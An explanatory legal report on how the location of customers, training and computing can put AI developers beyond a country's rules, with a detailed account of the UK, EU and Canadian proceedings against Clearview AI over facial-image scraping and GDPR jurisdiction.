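# Jurisdictional loopholes in AI regulation: how the location of customers, training or computing puts developers beyond the rules

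## How a country's law reaches a company abroad

Jurisdiction is a state's authority over people, companies and events. It is based on territory, so a state makes law for what happens inside its borders and enforces that law there. That principle is hard to apply to companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), because a company can register in one country, train its system on computers in another and sell it in a third, while the people whose photographs or writing went into the system live elsewhere.

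A country's law applies to a company because of a fact that links the company or its actions to the country, such as an office, a sale, a server or a resident who came to harm. Lawyers call this a connecting factor. A jurisdictional loophole opens when a law depends on one connecting factor and the company has only others, even if the company did not plan it. For example, a privacy law that covers only companies with an office in the country does not apply to a foreign company that has no office there but holds files on millions of the country's residents.

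### Three powers of a state

International lawyers divide jurisdiction into three powers, which Kamminga (2020) describes in *Extraterritoriality*, an entry in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of Public International Law. Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's power to make rules, adjudicative jurisdiction is the power of its courts and tribunals to hear cases, and enforcement jurisdiction is the power of its officials to enforce the results by collecting fines, seizing property or closing premises. A rule is extraterritorial if it applies to conduct outside the country that made it.

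A parliament can pass a law about conduct abroad without sending anyone there. A court can likewise hear a case about foreign events without leaving its own country, though domestic law usually limits which defendants it may summon. According to Ryngaert's *International jurisdiction law*, a US court can hear a suit over a company's activity outside the country only if the company is "essentially at home" in the United States. States rarely protest when a foreign court claims too much jurisdiction, but they may refuse to recognise its judgment.

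Enforcement is by far the weakest of the three abroad. Kamminga writes that enforcement without the host state's consent is "absolutely unlawful" because it violates that state's territory. An inspector from one country cannot enter a data centre in another and copy the disks without that consent. States can consent in advance by treaty, or case by case, but a state that gets no cooperation may be unable to enforce its rule about foreign conduct.

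Governments commonly get round this by putting pressure on whatever part of the company is within their reach. A court can order an internet company that does business in its country to hand over data it keeps on servers abroad. The United States wrote this power into its CLOUD Act of 2018. Before that, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), it had run into obstacles in getting data that American cloud companies stored in foreign data centres. Ryngaert considers it unsettled whether international law permits such orders.

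Courts and legislatures often limit the foreign reach of their own laws out of comity, the restraint that states show towards each other's laws and official acts. When they do not, the affected countries sometimes resist. In 1982 the United States forbade non-American firms to export oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, but eventually suspended enforcement after strong protests. The United Kingdom (in 1980) and the European Union (in 1996) passed blocking statutes, which forbid companies to comply with certain foreign measures. A company subject to both a foreign measure and a statute blocking it cannot obey one without breaking the other.

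### Territory, nationality and effects

A state also needs a basis for making rules about conduct abroad, and the usual starting point is the *Lotus* case. In 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight Turkish nationals, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch after the *Lotus* reached Constantinople. The Permanent Court of International Justice held in 1927 that no rule of international law forbade the prosecution, because the offence had taken effect on a Turkish ship, which counted as Turkish territory. The court also held that a state may not exercise power inside another state's territory without permission.

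Read literally, the judgment lets a state regulate anything abroad unless a specific rule forbids it. Neither Kamminga nor Ryngaert thinks states act as if they had this freedom. Both find that a state needs a real link to the conduct, which Kamminga calls a "sufficient connection" and Ryngaert a "genuine connection". Neither term has a precise definition, but states do have a short list of accepted grounds for jurisdiction.

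The oldest basis for jurisdiction is territory. It is easy to apply when everything happens in one place but harder when conduct crosses borders, because states often claim jurisdiction over a whole transaction when only part of it took place on their territory. An American court once took jurisdiction over foreign defendants partly because their emails had passed through a server in the United States. Ryngaert considers such fleeting links problematic because people cannot foresee which country's law will apply to them. An AI company faces the same difficulty when its cloud provider decides where a computation runs.

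Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. A company normally has the nationality of the country where it is incorporated. US sanctions rules go further and cover foreign firms controlled by American parents. Other governments have protested, but the United States has kept the practice.

Countries use the effects principle to regulate foreign conduct that has substantial effects within their borders. American courts developed it in competition law, and European authorities have since relied on it against companies including Google and Apple. Kamminga notes that states do not agree on its precise contents, which leaves open how large and how direct the effect must be. Ryngaert doubts that an effect alone is enough in criminal law, but states regularly invoke the principle in commercial regulation.

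Two further grounds matter for AI. States claim power over foreign acts that threaten their security, which is one justification for far-reaching sanctions and similar controls. They also use access to their markets, which *Becoming Suspicious Across Borders* (2026) lists with nationality and effects as a typical basis for extraterritorial rules. In this case, the state sets a condition for selling in its market without directly claiming power over what a company does at home. Ryngaert calls the sale a territorial "hook" and points to the EU, which requires data companies anywhere to follow its privacy rules if they want European customers. A company can avoid those rules by forgoing European customers.

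Extraterritorial claims have become more common, and the United Nations' *Extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2014) attributes this partly to the growing number of multinational corporations. But states often stop well short of what international law would let them do. According to Ryngaert, the limits tend to come from domestic doctrines, above all comity and the presumption that the legislature did not mean a statute to apply abroad. In 2019, for example, the EU's Court of Justice decided that the "right to be forgotten", a person's right to have search engines drop certain links, did not require them to remove those links outside the EU. An AI company therefore usually needs to know what a particular statute covers, and only rarely whether the state could have written a broader one.

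### Scope, avoidance and evasion

A statute's territorial scope determines which places, companies and people it covers, while its material scope determines which activities it covers, wherever they happen. The two are easy to confuse in AI law because so much of it refers to computing power. Regulators count the arithmetic operations (FLOP) a computer performs in a training run and compare the total with a fixed threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives two prominent examples, 10^26 FLOP in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and 10^25 in the EU's AI Act.

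A training-compute threshold gives no country power over any data centre. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) correctly treats it as a way of defining material scope. The AI Act's territorial scope depends on other facts, such as whether a company places its model on the EU market. A model trained with 10^27 FLOP that nobody offers or uses in the EU is well within the Act's material scope but outside its territorial scope.

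Companies can avoid a law by changing what they do or where they do it. After the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers used radiation and mutagenic chemicals to get plants with similar qualities that did not count as "genetically modified", so they could stay where they were. An AI developer can instead move the same training runs abroad.

Neither manoeuvre is necessarily illegal. Evasion means breaking a law that applies, for example by concealing a sale. Avoidance means arranging one's affairs so that the law does not apply. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025, *Red Teaming AI Policy*) take the word "avoision" from earlier legal scholarship to describe conduct near the line that complies with the letter of the law, runs against its purpose, and is profitable. Their examples concern the AI Act and are mostly predictions. The law is so new that they found little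 documented avoision of it, so they argued from parallels elsewhere, including the crops.

Ryngaert describes anti-evasion as a rare but apparently permissible ground of jurisdiction under international law. It lets a state reach someone who sets up a foreign structure to avoid its rules, but does not extend to genuine dealings between foreigners who have no other link to that state. It can therefore help a state regulate a company that moved abroad to avoid its rules, but is of little use if the company was never based in that state.

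### Making and selling a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Developing one costs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American firms doing so at five to ten. The developer first collects data, much of it from the public web. In pretraining, it runs this data through thousands of specialised chips to teach the model to predict the next token, a fragment of text. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, for example by rewarding good answers. In 2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20 per cent of total training computation, and many expected the share to grow. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which anyone who holds them can copy like any other file.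 Running the weights to answer a user's request is called inference, and it also requires chips each time.

These steps rarely have to happen in the same country. Software in one place can collect web pages about people everywhere. Training is the hardest step to move because few countries have the hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) distinguishes a "Compute North" with chips for training, a "Compute South" with chips for inference only, and a "Compute Desert" with neither. Inference is much easier to move. Microsoft and Amazon run data centres in many jurisdictions and can serve a customer from any of several. If a developer publishes its weights, users can run compressed versions of the model on ordinary computers, away from the cloud and any monitoring there. A developer can also keep a model for its own staff instead of selling it, which is known as internal deployment.

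The law may therefore treat one model differently at each step. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) raises the awkward question of what a European regulator should do about someone who adapts a model for a local purpose when an unrelated developer trained it on EU residents' personal data, probably in violation of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law.

### One firm, four countries

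Rules for frontier models can attach to this chain in three broad ways.

Compute-based jurisdiction applies rules because of the chips or data centres on which a developer trains or runs a model, through their location or their owner. Computing power appeals to regulators because, as CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains, it tracks capability, is fairly easy to measure and verify, and leads back to physical hardware. (CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.)

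Under developer-based jurisdiction, a country's rules apply because the company building the model is incorporated or headquartered there, has owners there or does business there. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour rules that cover large AI developers as companies, perhaps those that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing. A spending test would also have to require a link to the country, or it would cover every large developer in the world.

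Under effects-based jurisdiction, a country applies its rules to conduct that affects people or markets there, wherever the company, its servers and its customers are. The market trigger is a narrower version that applies only if someone sells the product or uses its output in the country.

Suppose a firm incorporates in country A, rents a data centre in B to train its model, sells only to customers in C, and trains on data about people in D. It has no office, server or customer in D.

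| Design | A (incorporation) | B (training) | C (customers) | D (people in the data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-based | Only if A's rules follow its companies' computing abroad | Yes | Only if the model runs on computers in C | No |
| Developer-based | Yes | Only if renting computers counts as business presence | Only if selling counts as business presence | No |
| Effects-based | Only if A feels effects | Only if B feels effects | Yes, if the model affects people or markets there | Yes, if using residents' data counts as an effect |
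| Market trigger | No | No | Yes | Only if someone uses the output in D |

B's position is less secure than it looks, because the firm can copy the weights out of the country when training ends. B may also have to share its claim with a fifth country, the home of the data centre's operator. Foreign operators are common. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 data centre projects outside the United States and found American companies operating 18 per cent of them, or 48 per cent by investment value. These are rough figures from public sources, and projects with 36 per cent of the value had no identifiable operator. They suggest that a government can host a data centre while another government has legal authority over the company running it.

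Whether an effects-based law in D reaches the developer depends on how the law defines an effect. Nobody in D has bought anything, and a resident whose photograph is in the training data may never learn of it. D's legislature can count this as an effect, or it can require something more, as the GDPR does when it covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Under a market trigger, D's law normally does not reach the developer. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the same limit in domestic rules for running AI models, which bind a foreign provider only if it sells into the territory or operates there. But if a customer in C uses the model's output in D, a law that covers use of the output would apply.

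The countries also differ in their power to enforce their rules. A can act against the firm's registration and its directors, B can order the data centre to cut the firm off, and C can stop its sales and seize what customers owe it. D may have a valid rule and win its case but still have nothing on its own soil to seize. It would have to ask A, B or C for help, and D's own law cannot oblige them to give it.

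## Clearview AI in the United Kingdom: customers that are all foreign police

The United Kingdom was in much the same position as country D when its privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), acted against Clearview AI in 2022. Clearview is an American company that copies photographs of faces from the web and sells searches of them to police forces and security agencies. It held pictures of people in the UK but had no office there and, by then, no British customers. On 18 May the ICO fined it £7,552,800, then worth €9 million, and served an enforcement notice ordering it to change its conduct. The ICO had found that Clearview broke ten articles of the GDPR, including those that protect sensitive data and those that let people see the data a company holds on them and have it erased.

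Clearview appealed that June, disputing both the breaches and the ICO's power to act against it. The tribunals have so far considered only the ICO's power, so no judge has yet ruled on whether Clearview broke the law.

### What Clearview does

Clearview's general counsel described the service in evidence to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO's decisions. The Upper Tribunal's appeal judgment, *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), reproduces the First-tier Tribunal's findings in full.

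Clearview collects images from public web pages using programs called crawlers. It runs a general crawler and also buys images from contractors, whose crawlers ignore the instructions some websites post to keep them out. None of these crawlers reaches pages that require a password. With each image, the crawler also copies the web address, any caption and, if the image came from social media, the name and text of the profile.

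Software then throws away the pictures without faces and converts each remaining face into a vector, a long list of numbers. Similar faces produce similar vectors, which Clearview stores close together so that it can search them quickly. In October 2022 the database held more than 20 billion images, and one estimate put its growth at 75 million a day.

A customer uploads a photograph of a face. The system converts it into a vector, compares this with the stored vectors and returns up to 120 pictures in order of similarity. A green circle marks a very close likeness and an amber one a weaker likeness, but the customer decides whether the pictures show the same person. The customer can then open the web page each picture came from, which may give the person's name, job or friends.

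Clearview can exclude pictures from a particular territory, but only roughly, because few of its pictures record where they were taken. It estimated in January 2022 that 2 per cent carried geographic coordinates. When it settled a case in Illinois that May, it blocked pictures whose coordinates placed them in the state and stopped making vectors from images on Illinois servers or on sites with words like "Chicago" in the address.

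Clearview is a Delaware company and had no corporate presence in the UK when the ICO acted. It had customers in the United States, Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic, among other countries. According to its general counsel, whose evidence the ICO did not challenge, all its customers were law enforcement or national security bodies, or their contractors.

Clearview also once had British customers, a small number of whom ran 721 searches during a trial between June 2019 and March 2020. The ICO mentioned the trial when it imposed the fine, but its lawyers did not argue before the First-tier Tribunal that the trial gave it jurisdiction, and the Upper Tribunal refused to find that the lower tribunal had erred by not addressing the point. The case is therefore a fairly pure test of whether a country can regulate a foreign company because the company holds data on the country's residents.

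### Articles 2 and 3 of the GDPR

The EU GDPR covers what Clearview did up to the end of 2020, when the UK's transition out of the EU finished, and the UK GDPR, an amended copy, covers what it has done since. The relevant provisions are practically the same, so the judges worked mainly from the EU text.

Under article 3, the GDPR applies to a company with an establishment in the territory, wherever it handles the data. It also applies to a company without one if the company uses data about people in the territory and this use is "related to" either of two activities. The first is offering those people goods or services (article 3(2)(a)), which is a market trigger. The second is monitoring their behaviour, so far as the behaviour takes place in the territory (article 3(2)(b)). The ICO relied on the second because Clearview offered nothing to people in the UK.

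The GDPR does not define monitoring, but its preamble gives some guidance. Under recital 24, a regulator should ask whether someone is tracking people on the internet, including the "potential subsequent use" of techniques for profiling them.

Article 2 sets the material scope, which includes almost any automated use of personal data, with four exceptions. Article 2(2)(d) exempts police and similar authorities when they deal with crime, because a separate EU law, the Law Enforcement Directive, governs that work. Clearview is not such an authority. Article 2(2)(a) exempts the use of data for any activity "outside the scope of Union law", and the case centred on this phrase. Everyone agreed that the ICO could not regulate a foreign government's police, but they disagreed about whether a private company that sells to those police shares their exemption.

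### The First-tier Tribunal's decision

The First-tier Tribunal heard the case in November 2022 and ruled on it on 17 October 2023. It first had to decide what counts as behaviour, and said that a description of someone's behaviour will contain a verb. A person's height or hair colour is not behaviour, but where they are, what they are carrying and whom they associate with can be. Sample search results showed people smoking and drinking, and revealed their jobs, their relationships and whether the police had arrested them.

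The tribunal found that Clearview's customers monitored behaviour, because they used the results to work out what people had done, predict what they would do and decide how to act. Even one search could count as monitoring. It found that Clearview itself did not monitor anyone, because sorting faces by their vectors was "an automated, mathematical exercise" that showed nothing about behaviour. But the customers could not have monitored anyone this way without Clearview's database, so the tribunal found that Clearview's work was related to their monitoring.

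The customers also had to be monitoring people in the UK. The tribunal thought that a database of billions of pictures inevitably included UK residents, and every search compares the new face with all the stored ones. A foreign force investigating crime at home was less likely to get a UK resident as a match, but the tribunal found it more likely than not that this happened, because some of the customers' investigations could be international. Clearview was therefore within the GDPR's territorial scope.

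The ICO lost on material scope. The tribunal accepted that all Clearview's customers carried out law enforcement or national security functions and used the service for those functions. It reasoned that the acts of foreign governments fall outside Union law and that Clearview handled its data in the course of those acts. The ICO pointed out that only Clearview's choice kept it from selling to commercial customers, but the tribunal judged the service as it stood in 2022.

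Under the tribunal's reasoning, a company can avoid the GDPR by choosing its customers, even if it collects the same data about the same people. The tribunal barely explained why the customers' exemption should cover their supplier. Clearview had not asked it to decide the case that way and had mainly argued that it was outside the GDPR's territorial scope.

### Whether a supplier shares its customers' exemption

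The ICO appealed, and the charity Privacy International joined the case to support it. Three Upper Tribunal judges heard the appeal in June 2025 and allowed it on 6 October 2025. They had three readings of article 2(2)(a) to choose from.

The ICO thought the exemption covered everything the EU has no power to regulate, including the acts of foreign states. Privacy International thought it covered only the matters that EU member states have kept for themselves, such as national security. It argued that foreign states did not need an exemption because the GDPR never applied to them. On either view, the question became whether international law protected Clearview.

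Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, offered the third reading. She argued that legislators do not write provisions that achieve nothing. The EU could not have regulated foreign states anyway, and its treaties already divided power between the EU and its members, so article 2(2)(a) must protect somebody else. She said it protected private companies whose work is bound up with the functions of a foreign state. In her view, an officer uploading a photograph and Clearview returning the matches were "two sides of the same coin", so a regulator that controlled one would control the other, and Britain would be regulating foreign police "by the back door".

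The Upper Tribunal adopted Privacy International's reading. The EU's Court of Justice had repeatedly held that courts must interpret the exceptions in article 2 strictly. In one case Max Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained that Facebook's Irish company was sending his data to its American parent, where security agencies could demand it. The court held that the agencies' possible use of the data did not take a commercial transfer outside the GDPR. In a later case it held that Latvia could not rely on article 2(2)(a) when it published drivers' penalty points, because road safety is a state task but not one like national security.

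Proops herself had compared the EU to a members' club whose rules bind only those who have joined. The judges agreed, and thought it would be strange for such a club to write a rule about non-members. They also accepted that article 2(2)(a) did little more than reassure member states that the EU was respecting their powers, but called this a legitimate purpose.

Clearview's reading had another problem. If international law already stopped the EU from regulating companies like Clearview, exempting them would be as pointless as the exemptions Proops had criticised. If international law allowed this regulation, the legislators must have chosen to be more generous to foreign states than the law required, and the judges found no sign of this in the text.

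The judges also did not think that Clearview's activities had merged with its customers'. The customer uploads a face and Clearview then searches for it, which the judges considered no more intertwined than any other exchange of electronic data between two parties. Clearview had collected and sorted its pictures long before any officer uploaded one.

The remaining argument was comity. British law can extend a foreign state's immunity to a private company, but only for acts the company does in the exercise of sovereign authority. Proops relied on a case about gold a mining company had deposited with Mongolia's central bank. The company sued a Canadian bank in London that it believed held the gold, and the Court of Appeal let the Canadian bank share the central bank's immunity because it was the central bank's agent. Clearview did not claim to be anyone's agent, which would have been awkward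 because elsewhere in the case it stressed its independence from its customers.

The judges knew of no legal authority that gave immunity to an independent company selling a service to a state on commercial terms. Clearview's private contractor customers might have had immunity of their own, but Clearview had to prove that they exercised sovereign authority, and the judges saw no evidence that they did.

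Clearview's concern for foreign states was still serious. If Britain ordered it to remove UK residents from its database, a police force in Mexico or Texas might fail to identify a suspect because of a British rule that its own legislature had never adopted. But the same argument would cover many other companies. Police forces also buy cloud storage, telephone records and software, and a British rule about any of these could affect what a foreign officer can do. An exemption on this ground would need a limit, and Clearview's argument about intersecting activities did not give the judges one they could apply.

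The ICO also argued that Clearview's reading would leave a gap in UK law. If Clearview sold its service to a British police force, the rules on law enforcement would cover the force, but neither they nor the GDPR would cover Clearview. The Upper Tribunal did not rest its decision on this, though it agreed that the results could be surprising. Privacy International's *Clearview and the long arm of the law* argues more strongly that police are exempt from the GDPR because other rules replace it, and that no such rules apply to their supplier. A colleague quoted in Privacy International's *Tribunal Confirms Clearview AI Bound by GDPR* adds that, under Clearview's reading, agencies could outsource their most intrusive work to companies outside the law.

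### Monitoring without anyone watching

The ICO still had to show that article 3(2)(b) applied to Clearview. It had won this point in 2023 only because Clearview's customers monitored people. On appeal it argued that Clearview also monitored people itself, by gathering every picture of them it could find and indexing the pictures by face.

Clearview replied that monitoring means watching or analysing someone. It said that nobody on its staff could see the data and that the system did not arrange it by behaviour. The company relied on *Soriano v Forensic News*, a 2021 case in which a British resident sued an American news site over its articles about him. The Court of Appeal had remarked in that case that merely collecting data about his behaviour might not amount to monitoring.

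The ICO's barrister gave the example of a hotel that puts a camera in its lobby and leaves it recording. The Upper Tribunal agreed that this is monitoring even if nobody ever watches the film, because the hotel records so that it can look if it needs to. In support, the judges cited recital 24, which refers to potential later use, and the guidelines of the European Data Protection Board, the EU's panel of privacy regulators, which count online tracking by cookies as monitoring. The point that Clearview files its pictures by face did not change their view, since anyone who wants to monitor people will sort the material by person.

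The evidence included Clearview's pictures of one man. They suggested that he had a child, and showed him smoking, performing music and carrying a handgun. More than one was a police mugshot. Clearview had gathered and sorted the pictures before any customer searched for him. Its marketing material presented the service as a way to learn about people as well as identify them. The judges concluded that automated collection, sorting and storage can amount to monitoring if the purpose is to allow profiling later, even if somebody else does the profiling.

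This broad definition has limits. The judges accepted that neither *Soriano* nor the guidelines support treating data collection alone as monitoring, and they gave weight to Clearview's sorting of the data and to its purpose. A developer that scrapes the web to train a language model also collects a lot of data about UK residents, but it does not normally sort the data by person or intend anyone to profile those residents. The judgment therefore probably does not cover this kind of scraping on its own.

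The comparison with a hotel camera is also weaker than the judges suggest. A hotel knows where its camera filmed someone, but Clearview copies pictures that other people took and posted, and it has no coordinates for most of them. This matters because article 3(2)(b) applies only to behaviour within the territory. The tribunals inferred from the size of the database that it must include such behaviour. That inference is probably sound for billions of images, but would be harder to defend for a small collection.

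### Monitoring by somebody else

The Upper Tribunal also upheld the First-tier Tribunal's original reasoning that article 3(2)(b) applied to Clearview because of its customers' monitoring. This gave the ICO a second basis for jurisdiction if a higher court decided that Clearview itself does not monitor anyone.

Clearview argued that article 3(2)(b) covers only the company that does the monitoring. It reasoned that the words "related to" apply to both article 3(2)(a) and article 3(2)(b), and that article 3(2)(a) covers only companies that offer goods or services themselves. It also cited EU documents from before and around the adoption of the GDPR that describe a company monitoring people itself. The judges gave these little weight because they were short, general summaries. They preferred the Board's guidelines, which give the example of an American cloud company that stores data for a health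 app. Because the app monitors people in the EU, the GDPR also covers the cloud company's storage. Clearview objected that the cloud company follows the app's instructions, whereas Clearview takes none from its customers. The judges accepted this difference but thought the example still showed that one company's work can be related to another's monitoring. They also noted that the article refers to "the monitoring" of people's behaviour without specifying who must do it.

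Proops conceded that Clearview would be in "grave difficulty" if the case depended on the ordinary meaning of the words. She relied instead on the presumption that legislatures do not mean their laws to apply abroad. In 2021 the Supreme Court had used it to stop the Serious Fraud Office from demanding documents held overseas by KBR, an American company with no presence in the UK. The statute let the office demand documents but did not mention foreign companies. Proops argued that where a law does apply abroad, courts should choose the reading that extends it least.

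The judges disagreed, because the presumption helps when the legislature has been silent, and article 3(2) expressly covers companies outside the territory. They distinguished the EU court's ruling on the "right to be forgotten" in the same way, since the provision in that case showed no intention to apply beyond the EU's borders. In their view, once legislators have chosen to regulate foreign companies, the ordinary rules of interpretation decide how far the law applies.

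Clearview also argued that even if one company's work can relate to another's monitoring, its customers' monitoring was outside the GDPR. The law should therefore treat that monitoring as if it did not exist, it said, which would leave nothing for Clearview's work to relate to. The judges held that articles 2 and 3 are separate steps. Article 2 excludes foreign police forces from the GDPR but does not exclude Clearview's own work. Article 3 then requires only that this work be related to the monitoring of people in the territory, not that the GDPR also cover the monitoring.

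Clearview's best argument on this point was about legal certainty. A company cannot know what each customer does with the results, and it is hard to obey a law whose application depends on facts that others hold. The Upper Tribunal replied that Clearview might not know what happened after a particular search, but knew in general, because it had sold the service as a tool for investigations. This answer is convincing against Clearview, but would be less so against a company that sells general-purpose software and has no idea that a customer uses it to monitor people in Britain. The judges refused to require "the strongest possible connection" between the two activities, and did not need to say how loose the connection could be, because Clearview's was very close.

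Proops also argued that it was disproportionate to impose the whole GDPR on a company because a few British faces might appear in foreign searches. The judges said that this could affect whether the ICO should have fined Clearview, and how much, but not whether it had the power to do so. They found that article 3(2)(b) sets no minimum amount of monitoring.

The Upper Tribunal found that the ICO had jurisdiction and sent the case back to a newly constituted First-tier Tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law. Clearview called the ICO's appeal "completely unprincipled", according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*.

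### The Court of Appeal

The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to an update of 19 December 2025 to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) describes Clearview's three grounds of appeal, but takes them from the written argument of Privacy International, an opponent of Clearview.

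1. Clearview does not itself monitor the behaviour of people in the UK.
2. Its work is not related to monitoring by its customers.
3. If its work is related to theirs, it is still outside the UK GDPR because it forms part of a service to foreign states.

Clearview must win the first ground to succeed. According to Privacy International, the company no longer claims any exemption for its own monitoring, so the appeal fails if the court finds that it monitors people. If it wins the first ground, it needs only one of the other two. The third ground matters only if the court decides that Clearview does not monitor anyone but that its work is related to its customers' monitoring. The Court of Appeal is therefore far from certain to rule on whether a supplier shares its state customers' exemption, because the judges could agree that filing faces is monitoring and stop there.

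At the hearing, Clearview maintained that its technology does not monitor behaviour. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports the company's warning that an order to delete data could end its business. The missing coordinates may help explain this warning, since a company that cannot tell which of its pictures show people in the UK may find it hard to delete only those.

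The Court of Appeal had not given judgment by early December 2026. If Clearview wins, the fine and the enforcement notice will probably be cancelled, because the ICO will have had no power to issue them. If it loses, the new First-tier Tribunal will consider the breaches and the size of the fine, more than four years after the ICO imposed it. The ICO would then have to collect any fine from a company with no presence in the UK. Clearview has left fines from other European regulators unpaid and is fighting a Canadian order over its database.

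## Clearview AI's unpaid European fines and the British Columbia order

Regulators in the European Union also found that Clearview had broken the GDPR, and four of them fined it between 2022 and 2024. Clearview denies that the GDPR applies to it, since it has no place of business or customers in the EU, but in the EU it has never challenged the findings in court.

| Country | Decision | Fine | Penalty for not complying |
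|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | None |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | None |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million | €5.2 million, added in 2023 |
| Netherlands | Announced September 2024 | €30.5 million | Up to €5.1 million threatened |

With the French penalty, the total is €95.7 million. Austria's regulator found that Clearview had acted illegally but did not fine it. According to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by a Greek newsroom with Italy's IrpiMedia, the company had paid nothing by April 2025. It also appeared to have kept the European data that regulators had ordered it to delete.

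The Greek regulator never expected Clearview to pay. Officials told Solomon that they had considered a reprimand but chose a €20 million fine for its symbolic value, a strategy one of them called "name and shame".

### Why a regulator cannot collect a fine in the United States

A Greek regulator normally passes an unpaid fine to the country's tax authority, which collects it like other public debts. This works against Google or Amazon, which have offices and money in Europe. Clearview has neither, and the regulator told Solomon that it therefore could not even register the debt for collection. Asking another EU country to collect it would not help, because Clearview has no offices or money there either.

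The regulator must therefore pursue Clearview in the United States, and must first deliver its decision to the company. The GDPR requires the foreign companies it covers to appoint a representative in the EU, who would receive such decisions, but Clearview never did. Greece sent its decision through its foreign ministry to its consulate in New York, which reported in September 2024 that nobody from the company had come to collect it. Italy tried the same route and got no reply. Delivery matters because an American court can refuse to recognise a foreign judgment if the defendant had no proper notice of the case.

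Greek officials have no enforcement jurisdiction in New York, so they would next need an American court to order the seizure of the money. American courts enforce many foreign money judgments under state law, but New York's statute, like those of most states, covers only court judgments and excludes taxes, fines and other penalties. A Greek court could turn the regulator's decision into a court judgment, but it would still be a fine.

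The exclusion rests on an old principle that one country's courts do not enforce another's penalties. In *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), the US Supreme Court asked whether the foreign law was meant to punish an offence against the public or to compensate an injured person. A GDPR fine goes to the state and does not compensate victims. If a Greek resident won damages from Clearview in a Greek court, the judgment would pass this test, but Clearview could still argue that the court had no jurisdiction over a company that was never in Greece.

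Governments can agree by treaty to collect each other's fines, but Solomon found no treaty between the United States and EU countries that covers Clearview's. A 2021 study for the European Data Protection Board warned that GDPR fines might be uncollectable abroad without such treaties, and suggested treating serious violations like cross-border crimes. France's regulator, the CNIL, has reportedly approached the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC can help only as far as American law allows and its leaders are willing, and the Trump administration has called foreign sanctions on American technology companies unfair.

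### Daily penalties, customers and directors

In 2021 the CNIL sent Clearview a formal order to stop, but the company did not answer it and later skipped its sanction hearing. The 2022 decision therefore also gave Clearview two months to stop collecting the data of people in France and delete what it had, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day it was late. In 2023 the CNIL decided that Clearview had not complied and charged it €5.2 million. Such penalties can work against companies that pay their fines, but this one only added to a debt that France could not collect.

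The Dutch regulator has looked for people within its reach. It warned Dutch organisations that they could face large penalties for using Clearview, which may keep the company out of the Dutch market but does not take away any existing customers. Clearview also had no consumer app that regulators could ask Apple or Google to remove, as others have tried with the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. The Dutch regulator is also investigating whether Clearview's directors are personally liable for the company's violations, since a director may travel to Europe or own property there even if the company owns none. It has revealed almost nothing about this inquiry, and told Solomon that even the names of the files would reveal too much.

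The privacy group noyb, led by Max Schrems, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers on 28 October 2025. Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add their own penalties, and section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act makes some deliberate misuse of personal data a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Prosecutors can charge managers as well as the company and can use the EU's arrangements for cooperation in criminal cases, which are much stronger than those between privacy regulators.

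The complaint has two weak points. Section 63 requires intent to make an unlawful gain or to violate someone's right to data protection, so prosecutors would need evidence that the managers had this intent. The managers are also in the United States, and extradition normally requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Copying public photographs is probably not a crime in the United States, so the threat is mainly to managers who visit Europe, as noyb points out. Prosecutors must also take up the complaint, and they had not yet done so when Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) appeared on the day of the filing.

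This approach also requires regulators to know who runs the company. Clearview's founders are public figures, but Solomon's reporters found other face-search services that operate anonymously, take payment in cryptocurrency and use hosts in places such as Belize.

### British Columbia and the "real and substantial connection"

Canada's regulators were in a slightly better legal position, because Clearview had done business in their country. Canadian police forces used the service, and some private organisations tried it for free. In early 2020 the federal privacy commissioner and those of Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia opened a joint investigation. Clearview withdrew from Canada that July. The commissioners reported in February 2021 that it had broken the law by collecting images of Canadians' faces without consent and for an improper purpose. They told it to stay out of the Canadian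 market, stop collecting facial images of people in Canada and delete those it had.

Clearview offered to stay away for another 18 months but refused the other recommendations. British Columbia's commissioner, Michael McEvoy, then made the recommendations binding within the province in *Order P21-08* (Information & Privacy Commissioner for BC, 14 December 2021). The order bars Clearview from offering the service to clients in the province and requires it to make "best efforts" to stop collecting residents' facial data without consent and to delete what it holds. Clearview challenged the order in court and lost in December 2024. Three judges of the province's Court of Appeal unanimously dismissed its appeal on 18 February 2026 in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (Iyer, 2026).

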